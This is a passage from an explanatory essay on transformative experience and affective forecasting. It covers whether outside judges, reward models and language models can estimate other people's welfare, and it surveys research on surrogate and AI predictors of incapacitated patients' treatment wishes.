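Kind accepts that people imagine new experiences by building on old ones, but thinks they can imagine much more this way than Paul allows. A hiker who knows other desert trails can add, remove and change details to imagine one she has never walked. Kind calls this "imaginative scaffolding". Someone who has loved parents, friends and a dog might use it to work towards imagining a parent's love for a child.

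Experiences are also hard to sort into kinds. Mountaineers often say that climbing Everest changed their lives in ways they could not have understood beforehand, but an expert climber has already been exhausted, frightened and short of oxygen on other mountains. If climbing Everest is a new kind of experience just because Everest is a different mountain, then so is eating each new strawberry, which Paul does not want to say. If it is not a new kind, then experiences can seem transformative to people who already had the material to imagine them.

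Kind thinks that imagining is a skill, and that most people give up trying to imagine parental love after a few seconds or minutes, though they would not expect to learn to juggle that quickly. Her examples of skilled imaginers include Temple Grandin, who designed equipment for handling cattle by imagining a cow's view of it. Animal handlers doubted Grandin's designs, but the designs worked. This is strong evidence that someone can predict how another creature will behave, but weaker evidence that they can tell what it feels, since the equipment could have worked even if Grandin was wrong about what the cattle felt.

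There is little direct evidence about whether people can imagine parental love before having children. At Kind's talks, a few audience members said they had seriously tried to and had got it mostly right. They were relying on their memory of what they had predicted, and parents who had got it wrong may have been less likely to speak up. Kind also leaves open whether imagining a new kind of love produces the same feeling as having it.

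Other critics make similar points without assuming that people have unusual skill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes an argument from Sharadin (2015) that people can work from the known facts of parenthood, such as having less money and less sleep, to what these feel like. Many childless people have been poor and tired. Nomy Arpaly suggests that people often fail to work out what an experience is like because they overlook details. For example, most people have never considered that hot coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach. A reminder can correct an oversight like this, even if the person never has the experience.

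Elizabeth Harman has raised a version of this objection, arguing that helping to care for a much younger sibling gives someone evidence about what being a parent is like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul replied that if Harman's earlier experiences were similar enough, she may already have known what becoming a parent is like, in which case having a child would not have been transformative for her. This reply preserves the claim that transformative experiences cannot be imagined beforehand, but it means that nobody can tell whether parenthood is transformative without knowing who is becoming a parent. It may be transformative for an only child who has never held a baby, but may not be for a woman who brought up her younger brothers.

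In *Transformative Choices*, Chang (2015) considers truly epistemically transformative experiences very rare. Kind grants that gaining a new sense, such as hearing for the first time through a cochlear implant, may be an exception. Even there, she raises the possibility that colours have a hidden structure. Trained musicians can use a chord's notes to imagine it without ever having heard it, although untrained listeners hear the chord as a single sound. If colours also had parts, Mary might be able to assemble red from experiences she has had, but Kind does not claim that they do.

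### Testing the argument with forecasts

If lacking an experience makes people unable to imagine it, their forecasts about it should be less accurate than their forecasts about familiar events. Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, tested this with the 84 forecasting studies that Levine and colleagues had pooled. They classed an event as transformative if it was both epistemically and personally transformative (such as a serious illness), and as ordinary if it was neither (such as a football game). They left out studies of particular emotions, which made up about 30% of the total, and studies that fit neither category.

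| | Transformative events | Ordinary events |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 4 | 44 |
| People | 926 | 4,104 |
| Average error (Hedges's *g*) | 0.706 | 0.697 |

Hedges's *g* measures the gap between predicted and reported happiness in standard deviations. Both averages are slightly below 0.8, the threshold for a large gap. Mathony and Messerli also tested whether the two averages were statistically equivalent, and found that they were. They concluded that being transformative does not make an event harder to imagine, and that Paul's main argument is therefore mistaken.

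Four studies are too few to support this. Mathony and Messerli's 95% confidence interval for the difference runs only from −0.03 to 0.02, but their calculation treats the 5,030 people as independent. People in the same study faced the same event and answered the same questions, so a peculiarity of one study could affect hundreds of them. If each study counts as one observation, the published statistics imply an interval of roughly half a standard deviation on either side of zero. The average error for transformative events could then be as small as 0.2 or as large as 1.2.

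Mathony and Messerli ignored whether each study found an overestimate or an underestimate, so that errors in opposite directions would not cancel out. This is reasonable for measuring the size of the errors, but it cannot show which way to correct them, and it means that chance errors raise the average instead of cancelling out.

Within each study, however, individual errors can still cancel out. Suppose half of a group expect parenthood to bring them a happiness of 8 out of 10, and the other half expect 2. If those who expected 8 later report 2, and those who expected 2 report 8, the average forecast and the average report are both 5. The measured error is then zero, although every individual forecast was wrong by 6 points. An accurate group average therefore does not settle Paul's claim, which is about whether an individual can know what an experience will be like for them.

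Happiness scales measure only part of what Paul means by subjective value. She thinks an experience can be valuable because of what it reveals, even if it makes someone less happy. Mathony and Messerli call the link between subjective value and happiness "a sensitive point", but argue that people who imagine their future lives usually care about being happy. They also admit they cannot rule out that participants used general knowledge instead of imagination. Someone with no idea what parenthood is like could still correctly predict that new parents will be tired and a little less satisfied.

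The meta-analysis is therefore weak evidence that forecasts about transformative events are no worse than others on average. Even if that result is right, it is not reassuring, because an error of 0.7 for ordinary events is already substantial. *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents* (McCoy and Ullman, 2019) suggests that one reason familiar choices can be hard is that people often have no settled preference and construct one when asked. In one experiment, researchers asked some people whether they would pay $10 to hear a professor read poetry, and others whether they would go if they were paid $10. The first group expected the reading to be a better experience.

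A small virtual-reality study gives some support to the idea that familiarity helps people predict their feelings. In *A pilot study investigating affective forecasting biases*, Loisel-Fleuriot, Fovet and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people short descriptions of 45 scenes, such as a beach with turquoise water. They predicted how pleasant each scene would be and how calm or excited it would make them, and rated how often they came across such a scene in daily life. They then watched 20-second videos of the scenes in a headset and reported how they felt. Their errors in predicting excitement were smaller for more common scenes.

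This result is preliminary. People overestimated their reactions only to pleasant and unpleasant scenes, which were also rarer than neutral ones. Rare scenes might therefore have produced larger errors because they were more emotional, not because they were unfamiliar. Within each type of scene, the link between frequency and error was moderate for the emotional scenes and close to zero for the neutral ones, and none of these results was statistically significant. A few seconds of video is also very different from a serious illness. If familiarity does reduce errors, it does not eliminate them, since the office workers choosing snacks misjudged even their own hunger.

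### Judging for someone else

Paul's argument is about people choosing their own futures, but other people often judge their welfare. *Expanding transformative experience* (Carel and Kidd, 2019) extends the concept to harmful experiences and to changes that build up gradually. Villiger points out that people rarely choose to become ill. A doctor, a relative or an overseer may still have to judge how bad an illness is for someone.

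These judges do not need to meet Paul's requirement that people imagine their futures for themselves. She requires this because she wants people's choices to be authentic, meaning that they come from the person's own point of view. One of her examples is Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy but decides against having one solely because of statistics about parents' well-being. Paul finds this bizarre because Sally's own feelings play no part in the decision. Villiger explains that, on Paul's view, a choice can fail to be authentic even if the person miraculously knows the subjective value of an experience without imagining it.

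Sally's doctor has no such reason to avoid statistics. A doctor who had disliked being a parent would serve Sally better by putting that feeling aside and looking at how similar people had fared. A patient might fairly complain that a doctor's judgement was inaccurate or disrespectful, but not that it failed to express the doctor's own point of view. An outside judge therefore doesn't have to use imagination, and can also draw on patients' reports, choices and moods, to the extent that these are reliable.

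The part of the argument about access still applies. For an outside judge, it becomes:

1. Part of a person's welfare in a state depends on what the state is like for that person.
2. A judge can imagine what a state is like only by building on similar experiences.
3. This judge has had no experience similar enough.

The judge therefore cannot work out that part of the person's welfare by imagination alone. This conclusion is much weaker than the claim that nobody outside a state can know how good or bad it is, because people can know what something is worth to someone without knowing what it is like. Suppose Mary, still in her room, has to choose a red or a green blanket for a friend. If her friend has picked green over red nine times out of ten, Mary should choose green, and she can be fairly confident in that choice although she has never seen either colour. Without any record of her friend's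 choices or reactions, she would have no basis for choosing.

Paul similarly separates the value of an experience from what it is like. She says a perfect physical duplicate of someone could have a child and then tell that person what value to assign to having one. The person could use that value in a decision, though Paul doubts the duplicate's description could teach them what having a child is like. Nobody has a perfect duplicate, so the practical difficulty is finding people similar enough to the patient in the ways that matter. A judge has to solve the same problem before applying an average from other patients to this one.

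This limit on imagination matters most if hedonism is true, but it can matter on an objective list theory too. Severe thirst may be bad enough to outweigh a patient's friendships and achievements, just as Paul says an unknown experience can outweigh a prospective parent's other reasons.

Having had a similar experience does not guarantee a good judgement either. Nagel's distinction between being a bat and behaving like one also applies between people. A mother whose baby slept well may imagine how she would cope in the place of a woman who is exhausted and has postnatal depression. Although she has had a child herself, she can still be badly wrong about what it is like for the other woman.

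Missing experience does not fully explain the errors that psychologists have measured. Villiger quotes a proposal by Carel, Kidd and Richard Pettigrew that healthy people rate life with serious illness lower than patients do because they lack access to what it is like. But lack of access alone would make their estimates err in both directions. Something else must make the estimates too low on average, such as a habit of picturing the onset of an illness. Outside evidence can correct for that bias even if the judge never learns to imagine the illness.

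A judge also does not always need an exact value. In the earlier example, the trips and working hours that a patient lost to dialysis were worth −3, and the alternative treatment was worth −8. Dialysis is better unless the thirst and tiredness are worse than −5 in themselves. If a judge relying on imagination can only place their value between −1 and −12, the judge cannot recommend either treatment. If patients' reports narrow the range to between −1 and −4, the judge can recommend dialysis without knowing what years of thirst are like. In some extreme cases, the judge needs no reports. Villiger mentions having one's legs amputated without anaesthetic, which people can rationally refuse without imagining it in detail.

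An AI system may be in Mary's position for every human state, since it may have no experiences to build on. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, how far knowledge requires embodied experience is an open question, and AI makes it more pressing. But a reward model does not need to imagine thirst to predict how people who have been severely thirsty will rate it, just as Mary does not need to see green to choose the blanket. The model needs data from those people, and extra ratings from people who have never been severely thirsty cannot replace it.

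## Reports from people who have had the experience, and language models trained on them

Mary could choose a blanket for her friend because she had a record of the friend's choices. People who have been through an illness or become parents often leave a fuller record, because they tell others about it. A judge who listens to them may be able to value a state without having been in it. Developers train language models on more of this testimony than anyone could read in a lifetime, so the models' predictions give some idea of how much a judge can learn from it.

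### Learning a value without learning what it is like

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, accept Paul's claim that nobody can know what a transformative experience is like before having it, but deny that this prevents anyone from estimating its value. Two people can taste the same sugar, and only one may prefer it to salt. The value of a taste to someone is therefore distinct from what it is like, and a person might learn its value without knowing what it is like.

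The main example is a free fairground attraction called the Mystery Closet, which offers an experience that almost no customer has had before. Thousands have gone in, and all of them report having valued it greatly. Mary, a potential customer, has no idea what happens in the closet, but these reports give her excellent evidence that she would be glad to have gone in. People can also judge bad experiences without having had them. Few people know what extreme torture is like, yet anyone would be right to turn down an offer of a couple of dollars to undergo it.

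Most testimony is less unanimous. Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, explains how to use it when people disagree. Suppose that 10% of parents value being a parent at 10, 60% value it at 3 and 30% value it at −12. A man who is thinking of adopting a child, and is sure his application would succeed, can use these percentages as his own probabilities:

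0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8

If staying childless is worth 0 to him, he should not adopt, even though 70% of the parents are better off for having a child. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why a judge needs to ask how much people gained or lost. A reward model trained only on which life each parent preferred would score parenthood above childlessness, because most of them preferred it.

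Paul would call a choice made this way inauthentic, but a doctor or an overseer can set that objection aside. Dougherty and co-authors report another reply from Paul, who agrees that testimony can guide Mary at the closet but thinks transformative experiences are still a special problem because people value them so differently.

Dougherty and colleagues answer that being unsure which experience one will have has nothing to do with transformation. Someone looking at a grey sky doesn't know whether they will walk home wet or dry, though both experiences are familiar. A prospective parent who wonders whether they will be delighted or miserable is unsure in the same way. Dougherty and colleagues accept that the evidence may be too sparse or confusing to support definite probabilities. If so, the remedy is better evidence, and having the experience oneself is only one way to get it.

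### A stranger's rating against one's own imagination

The philosophical argument shows that testimony can be informative, but not that it is more accurate than imagination. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert et al., 2009) compared the two using five-minute speed dates between students. According to Time magazine, some women first saw a photograph of the man and a profile with his age, height, home town and favourite film, food and so on, while others saw only the rating from 1 to 100 that another woman had given her own date with him. Each woman predicted how much she would enjoy the date, then went on it and reported how much she had enjoyed it.

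Women who saw only an earlier woman's rating made prediction errors about half as large, according to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*. Thirty-three women dated eight men, and the analysis covers 25 of them, presumably because the first woman to meet each man had no earlier rating to see. In a second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel about an evaluation by their peers, and predictions were again more accurate with another person's report.

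*My Imagination Versus Your Feelings* (Walsh and Ayton, 2009) points out that three-quarters of the women wrongly thought the profile would help them more. It also describes an experiment by Norwick, Gilbert and Wilson in which people received a prize and then did a tedious task. Later participants predicted their feelings badly if they knew what the prize was, probably because they pictured it and neglected the task. Those who knew only how an earlier participant had felt predicted accurately. That person's report already reflected the boredom, just as a patient's report reflects adaptation that an outsider would forget to imagine.

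The speed-dating study was small, and its conditions suited testimony unusually well because the woman giving the rating and the woman using it were both students who each met the same man for five minutes. Gilbert explains in Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) that the method works because people tend to react alike, and that it works less well when their reactions vary widely.

Reports from people who have had an experience also help others predict it only if those others use the reports. Walsh and Ayton asked people, nearly all of them students, to imagine having kidney disease and predict how happy they would be after a year, on a scale from 1 to 9. Some read that ten patients averaged 6.5, some read a description of dialysis, and some read both. Those who read only the average gave the highest predictions, but even they expected to be less happy than the patients were. Those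 who read only the description gave the lowest. People who read both relied less on the average than those who read it alone.

Ten patients are too few to establish the correct answer, so this experiment is weak evidence about accuracy but better evidence about how much weight people give to testimony. Later experiments with invented averages confirmed the pattern. People who read that others with an unnamed condition averaged 3 for happiness expected to be happier than that, and people who read that the average was 7 expected to be less happy. Raising the number of patients from 10 to 1,000 made no difference, which suggests that people weren't just being careful about a small sample. They may have thought of themselves as exceptions.

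In AI oversight, giving raters patients' reports along with a description of an illness would probably improve their ratings, but by less than it should. A developer could instead train a model directly on the reports.

### Predicting life satisfaction in 64 countries

Language models learn from reports mixed in with everything else people write. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four models could predict individuals' life satisfaction. The researchers took 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey, which had asked people how satisfied they were with their lives between 2017 and 2022. They turned each person's other answers into a profile, including age, income, health, work, country and how free the person felt. The models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B)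 then predicted the person's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10.

The models' predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for a linear regression, which takes a weighted sum of the facts in the profile. The largest difference, 0.43 points, is about as big as the effect of a major event such as marriage or losing a job.

The comparison was uneven because the researchers fitted the regression to the answers of about 51,000 people in the same survey and tested it on the rest, whereas the language models had no such training for the task. But a developer could realistically face this choice, and the result suggests that a simple formula fitted to answers from the right people can beat a large model that has mostly learned about such people from text.

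The errors were largest for people who rated their satisfaction at 4 or below, who are the most important people to identify for an assistant meant to protect people's welfare. Any method that keeps its predictions near the middle will do badly at the extremes. The regression did badly there too, but the language models did worse.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also compared how much each fact mattered in the survey with how much it mattered in the models' predictions. The models gave too little weight to income and to feeling free, and most gave too much to education. They also exaggerated how much poor health and unemployment lower satisfaction. Healthy people make a similar mistake when they imagine serious illness. The models may have learned it from what healthy people write, although the researchers did not test this.

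Differences between countries nearly disappeared. Among people with otherwise similar profiles, satisfaction in the survey ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it. The models mostly kept countries within half a point of the United States. They overestimated satisfaction in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe, and underestimated it in Mexico and Colombia. (Whether people in different countries mean the same thing by a 7 is a separate problem.)

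The models were less accurate for poorer countries with less internet use. Pataranutaporn and co-authors think this is because the models were trained on less text from those countries. This is plausible, but poorer countries differ from richer ones in many other ways, and a correlation across 64 countries can't show which difference is responsible.

As a partial remedy, the researchers told the Claude model that average life satisfaction in sub-Saharan Africa is typically lower than in most other regions. Its predictions for Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe fell towards the survey's results but remained too high. Its predictions also changed for countries outside the region, including some in Latin America.

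Much stronger models have appeared since and may make smaller errors, but they still cannot learn from reports that nobody wrote down.

A person's own account of an experience contains more than a profile does. Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Unfeeling*, collected about 33,700 Reddit posts in which people had named their own feelings. They hid the emotion words and had 14 language models guess them. The models seldom found the exact word, though some often identified the basic emotion behind it. Requiring an exact match is a strict test, since a post may fit several of the 251 emotion words equally well. For judging welfare, estimating how strong a feeling is matters more than finding the exact word for it.

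### Rating wins and losses

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, studied strength directly. They had ten models rate how it would feel to win or lose amounts between £0.20 and £12, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). They then fitted a curve to the ratings, separately for gains and losses:

strength of feeling = β × amount^ρ

The number β sets the overall strength of the feeling, and ρ controls how much the amount matters. If ρ is 1, doubling the amount doubles the feeling. If ρ is 0, every amount produces the same feeling.

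When nine chatbot models rated each amount in a separate prompt, ρ was between 0.01 and 0.37, compared with a standard estimate of 0.88 from people's choices. Two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated amounts with their own earlier answers in view, and rated all the amounts together in a single prompt. The formula gives the last column of the table.

| How the two models rated the amounts | ρ | Feeling about £12 compared with 20p |
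|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.16–0.20 | About 2 times as strong |
| With earlier ratings in view | 0.34–0.56 | 4–10 times as strong |
| All together | 0.87–0.98 | 35–55 times as strong |

The same model can treat a sixtyfold difference in money as minor or as nearly sixtyfold, depending on how a researcher asks. Marks and Vollberg suggest that a model asked about a single amount relies on general associations between events and feelings, but can spread its answers across the scale when it has other amounts to compare. The nearly proportional answers are not necessarily more accurate, because people's feelings do not rise in proportion to money.

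Eight of the nine chatbot models also rated gains as stronger than equal losses when they rated amounts one at a time. The ninth, Llama 3.1 70B, did so only above about £2. People doing the same task rate gains and losses about equally. Gemini 3 Flash was the most extreme. On average it gave about +38 to wins of up to £2 and about −26 to losses of £6 or more, so a small win seemed to matter more than a large loss. The gap between gains and equal losses disappeared for GPT-5 nano and reversed for Kimi K2.5 when these two models rated all the amounts together.

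Developers usually train chatbots to give answers people like, which might make them sound too cheerful. But the tenth model showed the same pattern without this training. Marks and Vollberg therefore suspect that the pattern comes from the text models learn from, because people use positive emotion words more often than negative ones, even though bad events usually affect them more. They treat this evidence as preliminary because it comes from one model and slightly different prompts. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) found a similar pattern in a series of OpenAI models, whose ratings of their own happiness had a higher baseline than people's.

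The models in Marks and Vollberg's study answered in the first person, as if they had won or lost the money themselves. The study therefore does not directly test how well models predict a user's feelings, and a model might answer differently about someone else. A direct test would have models predict how particular people will feel about an event, then compare the predictions with what those people report when it happens.

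If the pattern did carry over, a model that assessed symptoms one at a time would barely distinguish an hour of pain from a day of it, and would give too much weight to small comforts compared with serious harms. Asking the model about several conditions together might reduce both errors, but a developer would need patients' reports to know whether the new answers were better.

### Where reports run out

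First-hand reports are not available for every state. People with advanced dementia cannot describe it reliably, and people who die in a state cannot look back on it. Dougherty and colleagues suggest observing behaviour instead. A dog that bounds along a beach with its tail wagging is plainly enjoying itself, although no human knows what it is like to be that dog. Someone who has never been depressed can still see that a person who has stopped eating, sleeping and meeting friends is doing badly. Behaviour often shows whether a state is good or bad, but it is a poor guide to how good or bad, and it shows very little about someone who cannot move.

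Even when many people report on an experience, they may differ from the person whose welfare is in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from Sarah Moss. Suppose half of all women who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one should not assume she has a 50% chance of a miraculous experience. Moss argues that a woman who is unsure whether she will have an epidural doesn't know her chances either. She argues that prospective parents may be in the same position, because nobody knows which traits affect the experience.

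Pettigrew rejects Moss's argument as a defence of Paul's conclusion. A judge can act on a reasonable estimate without knowing that it is correct, and averages are often the best estimate available. But the example shows a serious practical risk. In Pettigrew's figures, parenthood is worth −0.8 on average. If someone could rule out being among the 30% who value it at −12, its average value for them would be 4, and the advice would reverse. Developers of models that predict a single patient's wishes try to reduce this risk by using information about that patient.

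Memory can distort reports even from people who have had the experience. Walsh and Ayton cite research showing that people misremember how they felt and tend to recall unusual instances of an event instead of typical ones. A former patient asked about dialysis may think of the afternoon when the machine failed. This is a particular problem for language models because people write most accounts afterwards. Someone in severe pain is unlikely to post on a forum, and few writers record their mood at random moments, as the dialysis patients with handheld computers did. A model trained on ordinary text therefore learns mainly how people remember a state and choose to present it.

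People's reports also depend on the words available to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Elizabeth Barnes's observation that society offers disabled people "brave inspiration" as a way to see themselves, but no equally familiar idea of a person thriving in an unconventional body. Someone who lacks a ready phrase for their situation may describe it in terms that mislead others. Listeners can also be at fault, as in Nomy Arpaly's example of a depressed person whose relatives are too confident in their own ability to imagine depression to believe the person's reports. Reynolds, in *Against Intuitive Horribleness*, argues that people should be suspicious when someone calls a condition intuitively horrible, because most uses of that idea already involve injustice towards those who have the condition. A developer who discarded disabled people's cheerful reports as implausible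 would make this mistake in the training data.

Finally, there are some experiences nobody has had yet. The first person to receive a new kind of brain implant can't ask anyone what it is like, so a judge has to extrapolate from whatever seems similar. Pataranutaporn and co-authors tested how language models do this by inventing ways of life, such as listening to unicorn voices every day or having a dinosaur as a companion. They gave the models fabricated research papers in which one of these raised life satisfaction and the other lowered it. Then they asked the models about people with habits that none of the papers mentioned, such as befriending creatures that speak riddles.

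For three of the four models, predictions changed smoothly as the wording moved from one invented habit towards the other. When the researchers swapped which habit was good, the pattern reversed. The Claude model's predictions barely changed. The researchers conclude that the models were relying on similar wording without understanding the concepts. This conclusion may be too harsh, since a person who believed the papers might also guess that hearing from other mythical beings would be pleasant. But relying on wording is dangerous when predicting new states. "Mild pressure in the head" could describe a harmless sensation from an implant or the start of an agonising one, and a model that relied on the phrase would give both the same score.

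### A predictor without feelings

People can draw on their own feelings when they imagine themselves in someone else's place, which *The role of simulation in intertemporal choices* calls simulation. A language model may have no feelings, and Marks and Vollberg note that its ratings are no evidence that it does. Lacking feelings could make a model a worse judge of other people's welfare, or help it avoid some of the mistakes people make when they simulate.

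The case that language models have an advantage starts with people's tendency to project their current state onto others and their future selves. Office workers choosing next week's snack are influenced by being hungry now, and gym visitors judge lost hikers differently after exercise. A language model is never hungry or thirsty, so it cannot project those states. Greater empathy also does not guarantee accuracy. In *Surrogate utility estimation by long-term partners and unfamiliar dyads*, people predicted how much a partner or a stranger would value various items, including some related to health. Their empathy questionnaire scores were related to how closely their predictions matched their own preferences, but did not significantly predict accuracy.

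The most accurate predictor in the life-satisfaction study was a weighted sum, a calculation that involves no feelings. So when many similar people have reported on a state, a method can predict the next person's report without simulating anything.

A model without feelings can still reproduce other people's projections. If healthy people write most of the text about kidney disease, the model may learn their fears of the disease more thoroughly than patients' experience of it.

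A language model's lack of feelings matters most where reports are scarce. Suppose a new treatment causes a kind of exhaustion that only a dozen patients have described, most of them as "tiring". A model has to work out how bad it is from that word and from accounts of other illnesses. An overseer who once had a severe infection can also remember being too weak to lift a cup, and may suspect that the patients mean something much worse than tiredness after a long day. Her memory may have faded, and the two kinds of exhaustion may differ more than she thinks, but her suspicion is still a good reason to ask the patients whether, for example, they could get out of bed.

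## Predicting the wishes of patients who cannot speak

We can usually learn how bad a state is by asking someone who is in it, but a stroke, a coma or advanced dementia can leave a patient unable to answer. Someone else, usually a relative, then has to decide about treatments such as a ventilator or cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the attempt to restart a stopped heart. Researchers have tested how well relatives predict the patient's wishes, and have more recently begun testing AI systems on the same task. These tests compare judgements about an unfamiliar state with recorded answers, although the answers come from people who were well enough to give them.

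### Wishes and best interests

Law and medical ethics recognise two standards for making decisions on behalf of patients who cannot speak. Under "substituted judgment", the decision-maker tries to make the choice the patient would have made. Under the "best interests" standard, they choose whatever most promotes the patient's overall well-being. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes the patient's preferences as central to both.

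The standards can still conflict. Suppose a woman always said she would rather die than live in a nursing home, but now has dementia and seems content in one. If she gets pneumonia, substituted judgment may favour withholding antibiotics, while her best interests may favour giving them. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. A predictor can help answer only the factual question.

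The standard varies by place and sometimes by family. Most American states direct doctors to relatives in a fixed order and instruct those relatives to use substituted judgment, according to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007). Some relatives decide by the patient's best interests instead. For *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 people who had made treatment decisions for a patient. Twenty-one liked the idea of a computer that predicts a patient's wishes. The other five said they would not use one because they had decided by the patient's best interests.

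### How often relatives are right

To test how well people predict a patient's wishes, researchers describe a situation to a patient who can still answer, such as a months-long coma with little hope of waking. The patient says whether they would want CPR or some other treatment, and their "surrogate", the person who would decide for them, separately predicts the answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by David Shalowitz and colleagues, combined 16 studies of this kind, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 scenarios. Surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and earlier conversations about treatment did not improve accuracy.

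Newer figures are similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a 2024 review, found that surrogates' accuracy ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. It also includes some evidence that conversation can help. In a 1994 study, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate, and in a 1997 study, listening to the patient talk about values with a researcher seemed to improve predictions. On the whole, though, talking seems to increase surrogates' confidence more than their accuracy. According to *I Wish I Knew*, the only apparent effect of talking is that surrogates less often say they don't know.

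Surrogates can also be right about most patients without being good at predicting their wishes. In a study of stroke treatment with the same main title as the 2006 review, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates were right about whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug in 96% of 200 cases. But 97.5% of the patients wanted it, and 97.5% of the surrogates predicted that they would, so their answers would have matched 95% of the time even if they had been unrelated. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused the drug.

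Surrogates may go wrong partly because they use themselves as a guide. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not fully set aside their own. Some errors may occur because partners differ in how much risk they would accept. Relatives may also have different priorities from patients. In *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients*, 88% of patients chose independence in daily life as a priority, compared with 65% of relatives, while 37% of patients chose living longer, compared with 52% of relatives.

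### Predicting from similar people

If relatives are wrong about a third of the time, statistics might do as well. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler tested a rule that knew nothing about the individual. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. On scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. (Both beat the usual 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.)

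The rule predicts that each patient would want what most people want. In a national survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75% of American adults would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Predicting refusal for everyone is therefore right for that 75%, but wrong for everyone who would want to be kept alive.

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version, the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains how it would work. Researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education, health, values and experience of illness, and ask which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations. A statistical model would learn how the answers vary with these characteristics. It would then use an unconscious patient's characteristics to estimate the probability that the patient would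 want a particular treatment.

The first version built with machine learning appeared in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). It used data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want CPR. One model used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted better than the participants' partners did, with up to 70.6% accuracy.

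The best model was modestly more accurate than assuming that everyone wants CPR. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* reports that 65.2% of older Swiss adults in the same survey programme wanted it. If the two samples were alike, always predicting "yes" would have been right about 65% of the time, and the best model improved on that by 5 or 6 percentage points. The comparison with partners still matters because hospitals currently rely on partners.

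### Adding the patient's own words

Critics of Rid and Wendler's proposal objected that even accurate statistics about similar people fail to respect the patient as an individual. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues responded by proposing a personalized patient preference predictor, or P4, a language model that would predict what the patient would choose. They would fine-tune the model (train it further) on material by or about the patient, such as emails, blog posts, interviews and health records.

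Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, give an example of the reasons the P4 might offer. John once emailed a friend whose father could not communicate after a stroke, and wrote that he would never want to be kept alive like that. John's family could weigh the email along with everything else they know about him. Earp and colleagues see the P4 as an aid for surrogates and doctors. They have not yet finished and formally tested a detailed prototype. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, writes that hospitals have not put AI surrogates of any kind into clinical use.

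Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a patient's email is better evidence of their wishes than a model trained on it. A family reading the email can see when the patient wrote it, to whom, and whether it was a joke, but fine-tuning discards this context. If the patient had written nothing relevant, the model would fall back on patterns in its general training data while still sounding like the patient. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that finds a patient's relevant statements and shows them word for word, with their dates and sources.

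This is a good argument for showing families the evidence, but someone still has to draw a conclusion from it. A patient may have written a hundred messages about independence, faith and fear of hospitals without mentioning ventilators. A search tool could find all the messages, but the family would still have to work out what they imply about a ventilator. Relatives are not very good at this kind of inference, and it would take experiments to find out whether a model would do better.

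The existing experiments are indirect. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which a language model with access to interviews predicted people's attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy. Marchegiani replies that the model had each transcript in its prompt, which is easier than learning from years of messages by fine-tuning. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the medical choices of 50 synthetic patients, whose data they had generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each choice was between two treatments that differed in survival, side effects on health and cost. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted 20 further choices with 70.5% accuracy. Given only five, its accuracy was 53%, where guessing would give 50%.

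### An agent that people trained themselves

A higher figure comes from Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*. They built ACPAgent, a GPT-4o system that acts as a person's stand-in for decisions about CPR, and tested it with 15 people in Singapore aged 40 or over. Participants told it which activities and goals mattered to them, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then worked through five scenarios, starting with a treatable infection and ending with weeks to live and a family in disagreement. In each, they recorded their own decision before seeing the agent's proposal and reasons. Their feedback went into the prompt for the next scenario.

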